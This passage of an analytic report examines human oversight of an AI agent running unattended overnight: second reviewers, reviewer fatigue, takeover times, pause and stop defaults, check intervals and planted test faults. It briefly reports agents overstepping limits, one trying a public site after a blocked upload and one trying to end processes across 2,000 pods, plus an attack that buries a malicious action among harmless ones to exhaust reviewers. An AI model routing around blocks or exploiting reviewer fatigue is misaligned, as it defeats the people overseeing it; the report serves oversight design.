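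The shortfall is small, but it occurs where a second reviewer is most needed. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 that it allowed, or 5.2%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100, if each tester's command counts as a separate case. A likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software.

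When reviewers tend to miss the same cases, the formula needs another term:

probability that both miss = *p* × *q* + *c*

Here *c* is the covariance, which measures how far the two reviewers' misses coincide. In Anthropic's test it was about 0.9 percentage points.

Two people may be more likely to miss the same commands than a person and a classifier. If two people with the testers' average catch rate made unrelated mistakes, they would stop about 25% of dangerous commands between them. But the engineer and her colleague had the same training, read the same prompt on the same kind of screen, and have both seen thousands of harmless commands from the same agent.

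Suppose the danger is obvious from the prompt for 15% of dangerous commands and not visible for the rest. An engineer who refuses 90% of the obvious ones and none of the others catches 13.5% of all dangerous commands, about the same as the testers did. Adding a second engineer with the same habits raises this to only 14.9%, because both see the same prompt. The second engineer would add more by looking at different evidence, such as the number of records in each database.

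### Two-person flight crews

Psychologists have tested whether a partner protects people against automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for oneself. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with 144 students, some in 48 two-person crews and the rest alone. In a simple flight simulation, they had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when to respond to events, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

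In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. The journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports the same result.

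A person who misses 1.85 events out of six misses 31% of them. If two such people made unrelated mistakes, they would both miss about 9.5% of events, or 0.6 out of six. An improvement that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews.

Another of Skitka's experiments suggests why it did not. Eighty students worked alone, half with the aid and half without. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid itself made people watch less closely, and both members of a crew had the same aid.

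Real crews might do better than these students, who had only a few minutes' practice. The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic and could not press the buttons. In a parallel NASA study with professional pilots, two-person crews also showed automation bias, but the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

### Two nurses checking one medicine

Hospitals have used second reviewers on a much larger scale, and many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. This should help, because people find other people's errors more easily than their own, according to *Independent double checks*, a bulletin from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. But the benefit has been hard to demonstrate. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Only one of those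 three linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, and none of the 13 examined harm to patients.

Even when a second person helps, the benefit can be small. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* summarises an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. At those rates, the second nurse prevents one error in about 1,160 medicines.

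Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Nurses did more than 93% of the double-checks the hospital required, but the two nurses worked independently in only 1% of them. In nearly all the others, one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. Errors, most of them not necessarily serious, were about as common after a required double-check (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100).

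The Sydney nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it (29 per 100 doses, compared with 37). Less experienced nurses did this more often, perhaps because they asked for help when they were unsure. A request for help, unlike a routine signature, gives the second nurse a reason to look closely. However, the nurses chose which doses to check, so the double-check may not explain the whole difference.

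Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied a children's intensive care unit that dropped most of its mandatory double-checks. Error rates and harm to patients did not differ before and after the change. A double-check had taken 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took about two. The unit counted only errors that staff reported, so it could have missed a change in unreported errors.

Randomised trials give more support to double-checking. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, had pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient and planted errors for them to find. Seven of the 21 pairs who had to double-check found an error, compared with two of the 22 pairs who did not have to. The relative improvement is large, but the sample is small, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the error.

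*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) reports a newer trial that required the two nurses to work separately. This helped experienced nurses find more errors but did not help those early in their careers, and it added about five minutes for each set of medicines. The lack of independence may therefore explain part of the weak results in hospitals.

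### Why partners rely on each other

People often put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

If the overnight company had two reviewers, the engineer might approve a doubtful command because her colleague would look at it next, and the colleague might approve it because she already had. Suppose each would catch 60% of dangerous commands alone. Together they would catch 84% if they kept up their effort and made unrelated mistakes. But if having a partner lowered each one's catch rate to 37%, the pair would catch about 60%, the same as one reviewer alone.

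Rank can also weaken a second check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. It also lists obstacles such as interruptions and having no second nurse nearby. A completed form shows that two people signed, but not whether the second one thought about the medicine. In a hospital exercise described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

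Many people also prefer to check together, including three-quarters of practitioners in a 2016 study cited by ISMP. Only a quarter considered independence essential. Software could make independence easier to enforce than it is on a ward. It could hide the engineer's decision from her colleague until the colleague had also made one, and hold the command until both had approved it, but they could still discuss it by telephone.

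Backups can weaken attention too. An engineer may worry less about dozing off if she knows the system will wake a colleague. If the system calls three colleagues at once, each may assume that another will answer. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight requires explicit assignment, so the company should name one backup for each night and make sure that person knows.

### How long does it take to take over?

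A backup who answers the telephone still has to reach a screen and work out what is happening. Gaube and colleagues say that a handover, their term for the transfer of control from an AI system to a person, is safe only if the person understands the situation well enough. Even someone already in the room needs time to gain that understanding. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, cite studies that put this time at around 20 seconds or more.

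A second person who is called from elsewhere needs time to arrive and understand the situation. Wróbel and colleagues asked 47 ship's masters how long this took them when a junior officer called them to the bridge. Their estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, though some were much longer. The table compares these times with the overnight agent's pace of one command every five seconds.

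| Person taking over | Time needed | Commands the agent issues meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Someone already in the control room | 20 s | 4 |
| Master called in an emergency, average estimate | 2.9 min | 35 |
| Master called for a routine reason, average estimate | 6.1 min | 73 |
| Master called in an emergency, longest estimate | 10 min | 120 |
| Master called for a routine reason, longest estimate | 30 min | 360 |

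The masters usually had enough time. On average, they remembered needing 3.1 minutes to act in their most stressful calls and having 8.1 minutes. An agent can delete a table of records in less than a second, so the company's backup may have no such margin.

The masters also had an officer to explain the problem. For the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the messages and alarms on the bridge that way. A backup who takes over because the first person didn't answer gets no handover and has to rely on the less useful source. If the engineer is asleep, her colleague has to work out what happened overnight from the agent's log.

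These figures are rough, because the masters estimated them from memory and the sample was small. They are probably optimistic for the engineer's colleague, because a master lives a short walk from the bridge and has trained for emergencies, while the colleague may have to wake up at home, find a laptop and log in.

Calling one more person helps little if a company runs many agents and ten of them need attention at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene.

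The company can avoid much of this race by pausing the agent when the telephone starts ringing. At present the agent keeps running for up to ten minutes while the system waits for the colleague, long enough for 120 commands. If the agent paused first, the colleague could take half an hour to understand the log without the agent making further changes to the records. But the pause would briefly interrupt the agent's work whenever the engineer had merely been slow to press the button.

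### Continuing, pausing, stopping or withdrawing access

If nobody answers, the system applies the default the company chose. Letting the agent continue provides no protection, but it avoids interrupting useful work. Pausing the agent keeps its place in the task, so a person can resume it later. Stopping the agent ends its process, and somebody has to restart it. Withdrawing access leaves the agent running but cancels its passwords or permissions, so it can no longer reach the database.

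| Default action | When it suits the task | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A mistake is cheap and easy to undo, or an interruption would be dangerous | A fault goes on causing damage |
| Pause | The work can wait and the agent can hold its place | Programs that the agent has already started may keep running |
| Stop | Nobody should resume the session without a fresh start | Half-finished changes and lost work |
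| Withdraw access | The agent or its programs may ignore an order to stop | The agent may try another route, and cannot finish or repair its changes |

A blocked agent could realistically try another route. Anthropic reports that when one of its agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. A company that cancels an agent's access to one system without pausing the agent may push it towards a worse option.

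Withdrawing access also works only where the company has control. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can control all the agents in a system it governs alone, but not when other organisations' agents take part. The overnight company can cancel a password for its own database, but it cannot recall records the agent has already sent to a supplier's agent.

Whether an agent should pause or continue depends on what it could do unattended. As with checking an alert, a pause that would prevent a loss is worthwhile if the probability of the loss times its size is greater than the harm from pausing.

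Suppose a pause until morning wastes 400 minutes of staff time, and a serious fault wastes 20,000 minutes of the company's and its customers' time. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of such a fault is above 2%. The risk may be lower than that while the agent is only copying and the old database is intact, and higher once the agent has permission to delete, so the company might choose a different default for each stage of the job.

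### When stopping does damage

Stopping an agent partway through a job can leave a database in a worse state than finishing the job or never starting it would. Suppose the agent moves each record by deleting it from the old database and then writing it to the new one. If the system stops the agent between these two steps, the record is in neither database. Writing first and deleting later is safer, because an interruption then leaves an extra copy instead of a missing record.

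Databases offer a more general solution called a transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the agent stops halfway through a transaction, the database undoes the unfinished changes. But if the agent only pauses there, the database may keep the affected records locked until the transaction ends, and other programs that need them have to wait, possibly until morning.

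A company can therefore let the agent finish its current batch before it pauses, which works well when the only problem is that nobody has pressed a button. If a monitor detects the agent corrupting records, finishing the batch corrupts more of them, so an immediate stop may be better even though someone will have to repair the unfinished work. The system must have the reason for the stop in order to choose between the two.

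Ending a process can also destroy work outside databases. In another incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to end processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An emergency stop that covered too many programs could do similar damage.

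False stops also give people a reason to switch the system off. Over 200 nights, the engineer faces 3,200 presence checks. Suppose she misses one in 100 because she is making coffee or talking to someone. Without a backup, the agent would stop unnecessarily 32 times, or about once a week if she worked every night. A colleague who answered four calls in five would reduce this to six or seven stops. Preventing unnecessary stops may be the most frequent benefit of a backup, although the colleague would have to be available for all 32 calls.

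Permission prompts show how people react to repeated interruptions. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Anthropic also reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Some may have had good reason, such as working where the agent could do no harm. But if a default action often stops sound work, the engineer will be tempted to turn it off too, and will then lose its protection.

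### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some that select job applicants or assess whether people can get credit. According to Gaube and colleagues, the article is meant to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place.

Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect problems and disregard their output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt a system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A button that cut off the overnight agent between deleting a record and rewriting it would be a poor example of this, because it would not leave the records safe.

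The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's crew experiment suggests that awareness reduces only one of the two kinds of error the bias causes. Students who learned about the bias obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages reduced neither kind of error.

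Article 14 bars an organisation from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face in a crowd matched against a list of wanted people, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule requires the independence that nearly all the double-checks in Sydney lacked. It also sets a cautious default, because the organisation may not act if either person fails to answer. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

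Article 14 sets no time limit for a response and does not require escalation to a backup, so companies could satisfy its general wording with very different arrangements. An agent that copies customer records would not normally count as high-risk, so the overnight company could probably choose its own arrangement.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

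## How should the interval and the question be chosen?

A shorter interval between checks reveals an absent supervisor sooner, but it also adds prompts, and people tend to read prompts less carefully as they accumulate. The company that runs its agent overnight chose to have its engineer press a button every 30 minutes. To judge that interval, the company needs to know how much the agent can do between checks and how long a fault stays visible. It also has to decide what to ask the engineer, because she can press a button without reading anything.

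### How long the agent runs unwatched

Suppose the engineer falls asleep at a random moment in an interval of length *T*, and the system calls her colleague a time *d* after the next signal. On average, half the interval passes before that signal, so

average time until the call = *T* ÷ 2 + *d*

longest time until the call = *T* + *d*

The engineer has two minutes to respond, so *d* is two minutes. The table compares four intervals for an agent that issues one command every five seconds.

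| Interval | Checks in eight hours | Average time until the call | Commands in that time | Longest time until the call | Commands in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 96 | 4.5 min | 54 | 7 min | 84 |
| 15 min | 32 | 9.5 min | 114 | 17 min | 204 |
| 30 min | 16 | 17 min | 204 | 32 min | 384 |
| 60 min | 8 | 32 min | 384 | 62 min | 744 |

Cutting the interval from 30 minutes to five brings the telephone call forward by 12.5 minutes on average but adds 80 prompts a night. Even at five minutes, the agent would issue 54 commands before the telephone rang, and any of them could delete a table. No practical interval protects against a single irreversible command, so the agent has to wait for permission before it runs one.

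For slower damage, the company can look for the interval with the lowest total cost. Let *H* be the length of the shift, *c* the cost of one check, *p* the probability that the engineer falls asleep during the shift, and *r* the expected loss for each minute the agent runs unattended. The checks cost *c* × *H* ÷ *T*, and the expected loss is *p* × *r* × (*T* ÷ 2 + *d*). Their sum is smallest when

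*T* = √(2 × *c* × *H* ÷ (*p* × *r*))

Suppose a check takes ten seconds, the engineer dozes off on one night in five, and the agent, if left alone all night, would lose 20,000 minutes of work on one night in 200. The average loss is then about 0.21 minutes of work per unattended minute, and the best interval between checks is about 62 minutes. If permission to delete raised that average loss 100-fold, the best interval would fall to a tenth of that, or about six minutes.

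These inputs are invented, and the formula assumes that an engineer who is awake will stop the fault. It also assumes that frequent prompts don't make her less careful, which is probably wrong.

### When asking more often makes review worse

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a human reviewer who tires. An automated guard gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run without review and the rest go to the reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

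The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review:

reliability after *n* reviews = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is fully reliable for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls to 50% after 50 reviews and 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
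|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones through, but one that escalates too many uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions before a dangerous one arrives. An attacker could exploit this by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% of them prevented the attack from succeeding until there were about 100. With enough harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard.

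No human reviewers took part. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The 125 actions were deliberately difficult, and one person decided which were dangerous. The simulated reviewer never recovers from fatigue. It also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

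The model also predicts that the overnight engineer would be perfectly reliable, because 16 checks a night is below a capacity of 25. But in the app-store experiment, students became less careful within three weeks even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day. So the model suits long runs of permission prompts better than occasional presence checks.

Escalating less can help even if the filter that chooses which prompts to show is imperfect, though. In a session of 100 prompts with one dangerous command at a random position, a user with a 17% chance of catching it in the first half and a 5% chance in the second would have an 11% chance on average. A filter that removed 50 harmless prompts would raise this to 17%, if the extra prompts had caused the decline. The filter could let about 35% of dangerous commands through unseen by the user before the advantage disappeared.

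### Lasting faults and repeated misses

Now suppose that a fault lasts an hour and is visible at every check, such as a table that the agent is steadily filling with the wrong addresses. One check with a 17% catch rate finds it 17% of the time. Six checks with a 5% catch rate find it with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶ ≈ 0.26

if each miss is independent of the others. If someone who misses the fault once always misses it, the six checks find it only 5% of the time.

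| How long the fault is visible | Do misses repeat? | One check an hour, 17% catch rate | Six checks an hour, 5% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | No | 17% | 26% |
| 60 min | Always | 17% | 5% |
| 10 min | Makes no difference | 3% | 5% |

Frequent checks are better for a ten-minute fault even if misses always repeat, because an hourly check has only a one in six chance of coming while the fault is visible. For the hour-long fault, the better interval depends on why people miss it. An engineer who glanced at the wrong part of the screen gets another chance ten minutes later, but one who has stopped opening the log, or who misunderstands what a correct record looks like, will probably miss the fault again. Six checks would do better than one if misses always repeated in less than about 44% of cases and were independent in the rest.

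The catch rates here come from single commands, so they only illustrate the choice. But they suggest that companies adding checks should also vary the reviewer or what the screen shows, to make repeated misses less likely.

### Fewer alarms

Refineries and power stations have limited their alarms for decades. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, lists about 150 alarms a day per operator as acceptable and about 300 as the maximum manageable.

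These limits address whether an operator has time to respond, not how many faults the operator will notice. One alarm every ten minutes is 48 in an eight-hour shift. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, so a rate that suits a refinery could be too high for reviewing commands.

ISA-18.2 also reserves the word "alarm" for an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. The engineer's half-hourly chime would not qualify, because it sounds whether or not anything is abnormal.

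It matters which alerts the company removes. If one alert in 200 is real and the company removes 180 false ones, one of the remaining 20 is real, which gives the engineer more reason to investigate. If it removes 90% of alerts at random, the share of real alerts stays at one in 200 on average, and the company will probably remove the real one. Hospitals have managed to cut useless alarms, although the evidence that nurses then respond better is weak. Fewer alarms should slow habituation, but people can still overlook a fault because faults are rare.

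### Changing a check's appearance and timing

The best long-term evidence supports warnings that change their appearance. In the app-store experiment, these warnings prevented about two-thirds of the three-week decline in how often students refused risky apps.

The remaining third suggests that people also get used to variety. The researchers rotated 16 designs in sets of four, but a company running checks for years would need many more. A check with no fixed appearance may also be easier for an attacker to imitate. A simpler precaution is to make the check look different from ordinary messages, because habituation to everyday notifications can carry over to a rare warning that resembles them.

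Irregular timing stops the engineer from planning around the timer, for example by taking a 25-minute nap after each press. It slightly delays the call for help, because she is more likely to fall asleep during a long interval than a short one. If the intervals average *m* and have standard deviation *s*, the average wait for the next signal is

*m* ÷ 2 + *s*² ÷ (2 × *m*)

Replacing a fixed 30-minute interval with intervals spread evenly between 15 and 45 minutes raises the average wait from 15 minutes to 16.25 and the longest wait from 30 minutes to 45.

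This drawback is small, but the benefit is uncertain. Australian railways disagree about random intervals, and neither side has published measurements. The timing of Tesla's reminders also varied, but drivers still learned how long they could ignore them.

### Questions that require reading

Another remedy is to require people to look at the relevant information before they can respond. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested this in *Harder to Ignore*, their follow-up to the dialog-box experiment. Two designs forced people to interact with the text that changed, and heavy repetition of these designs did not reduce the share who responded to the change.

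The same team had earlier compared several such designs after heavy repetition. With these designs, between 44% and 74% of people noticed the new text immediately, compared with 14% for the ordinary box. Retyping the text worked best but took the longest. Swiping across it still added three or four seconds after practice. At four seconds each, swiping would take the engineer about a minute for 16 checks, but more than six hours for all 5,760 of the agent's commands.

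These experiments lasted minutes and involved no real risk, so they don't show that the effect lasts over months of use. People can also interact with text without judging it. For example, an engineer can retype "delete customers_old" without wondering whether the new table is complete.

The content of the question also matters. Zhong and colleagues criticise approval prompts for showing commands instead of what those commands will do to the user's files. An engineer can make a better decision from "This will delete 48,210 records, of which 312 have no copy" than from "Run cleanup.py?" The system has to get those numbers from the database rather than from the agent, because an agent that miscounted would repeat its mistake in the prompt.

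Reviewers may also disagree when the question is vague, such as "Is this safe?" Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less than that, but the company can avoid some disagreement by asking whether an action breaks a written rule.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers what assumption an approval rests on, or having them record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Before the screen shows how many records the agent has copied, the engineer might enter the number she expects. Mitchell and colleagues give no effect sizes for agents, and note early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI.

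A question can become routine if its answer seldom changes. If the right answer to "Is any table incomplete?" is almost always "no", the engineer will learn to click "no". If she instead has to choose from four options and the correct one varies, she has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing right once and a 1 in 256 chance of guessing right four times in a row. The company can then detect guessing from her score. But she may still learn to find the one number she needs and ignore the rest of the screen.

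### Planted faults

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener whether they spotted the weapon. This makes targets less rare and measures how many the screeners catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people found more rare targets after short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback. The improvement came largely because people became more willing to report a target, which also tends to produce more false alarms.

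Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for people who oversee AI agents. If a reviewer misses planted errors, the employer could give them a break, a different task or more training. The tests would be easy to run, because the employer only has to alter what the reviewer sees, as in Anthropic's study.

If the engineer sees 400 planted faults for every real one, she may treat a real one as another test and feel no urgency. The system should therefore require the same response to both, and reveal a test only after she has answered. She might also learn to recognize planted faults, so someone has to keep writing new ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring engineers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well instead of reviewing carefully.

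### Rest and rotation

Half-hour rests prevented the decline in Mackworth's clock experiment. Two engineers could follow that pattern by alternating every half-hour, but they would need 15 handovers in eight hours. If each took six minutes, as ships' masters estimated for a routine call, handovers would take an hour and a half in total. Two-hour turns would need only three handovers, but Mackworth's observers were already doing worse within the first hour.

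Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks, but again give no measurements for agents. Rotation doubles the staff needed if the resting engineer can do no other work. Rotation should help most with long watches and less with habituation, which tends to return faster after each break.

### Automated review of routine actions

Automated review removes more prompts than any other remedy, and the catch rate of Claude Code's classifier did not fall during long sessions. Engineers can improve a classifier with practice attacks. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into recordings of coding sessions, and that changes to Claude Code's classifier then cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about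 2% of those the old version had caught. A company should therefore repeat its old tests after every change.

Some requests should never reach a reviewer, because a tired user might approve them by reflex. In auto mode, the classifier always blocks certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To carry out a blocked action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

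Automated review makes people complacent, because they check a reliable machine less. Conklin and colleagues propose keeping every automated decision for later audit and regularly sending some routine cases to a person anyway. Their system would also hold back minor alerts when the operator is busy, but it would become more cautious whenever an attack is more likely, regardless of the operator's workload. For each case, it could log the decision, show the operator the riskiest step, request a full review or call in outside help. The design is untested, and Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that it could itself encourage rubber-stamping.

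### A specification for the overnight agent

The company can combine several of these remedies. The agent has permission to read the old database and write to the new one, but not to delete. Software checks each command against those limits and compares records in the two databases throughout the night.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Interval | Random, between 45 and 75 minutes, averaging an hour |
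| Question | "Which of these six changes, if any, breaks the migration plan?" |
| Source of the answer | The database server's log, which the agent cannot alter |
| Planted faults | One false entry on the screen in a quarter of checks |
| Time to respond | Two minutes to open the question, then five to answer |
| If she misses either deadline | The agent finishes its batch and pauses, and the system calls a named colleague |
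| If the colleague does not answer within ten minutes | The agent stays paused until morning |
| Deletion of the old database | In the daytime, after automated comparisons, a tested backup and separate approval by two people |

The six entries summarise the past hour's work in plain language, such as "Skipped 312 customers with closed accounts". A program can check whether two addresses match, but the engineer is more likely to know whether the company wanted to keep closed accounts. The agent pauses if she reports a real entry. If the entry was planted, the screen shows that it was a test and the agent carries on.

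The hourly interval comes from the earlier formula. If the engineer falls asleep, the agent runs for about 33 minutes on average, and at most 77, before the system sends it a command to pause. With the old button, it ran for 27 minutes on average and 42 at most, including the ten minutes spent waiting for the colleague. The longer time is acceptable only because the agent can't delete anything and the automated comparisons continue while she sleeps. If either condition fails, the company should shorten the interval or keep the agent paused.

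The question also takes longer than a button press. At three minutes each, eight checks a night take 4,800 minutes over 200 nights. If one fault in that time would otherwise waste 20,000 minutes, the engineer has to catch at least 24% of such faults, early enough to prevent the whole loss, for the question to save as much time as it takes. The 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers would have been too low.

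The main measurement is therefore her catch rate on planted faults. There would be about two a night, or 40 in a month of 20 nights. If she caught half, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, so one month gives only a rough estimate. The company should also count how often she reports a harmless entry, since someone who reports an entry every time will catch many planted faults without reading carefully.

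It would be more useful to record whether the engineer opens the details behind an unusual entry than how long they take to respond. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who stops asking for more information has probably stopped reviewing. A slow response doesn't necessarily indicate a careful review, since the code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* took longer to respond as the months passed, yet wrote fewer comments.

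Once a month, on a night she chooses, the engineer should leave a check unanswered. The company can then confirm that the agent pauses and measure how long her colleague takes to answer and to understand the situation.

The company could test whether the question works better than the old button by randomly assigning engineers to one or the other and planting the same faults in both groups' logs. Distinguishing a 17% catch rate from a 5% one would take about 100 planted faults, or 50 nights, per group, and more if a few engineers produced most of the results.

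The company should decide beforehand what results would make it change the scheme. An engineer who normally catches 80% of planted faults would miss five or more out of ten only about 3% of the time, so that many misses is a good reason to give her a rest and rewrite the question. If the whole team's catch rate stays below 24%, the company should drop the question, keep a simple button to check that engineers are awake, and put the time saved into better automated comparisons.
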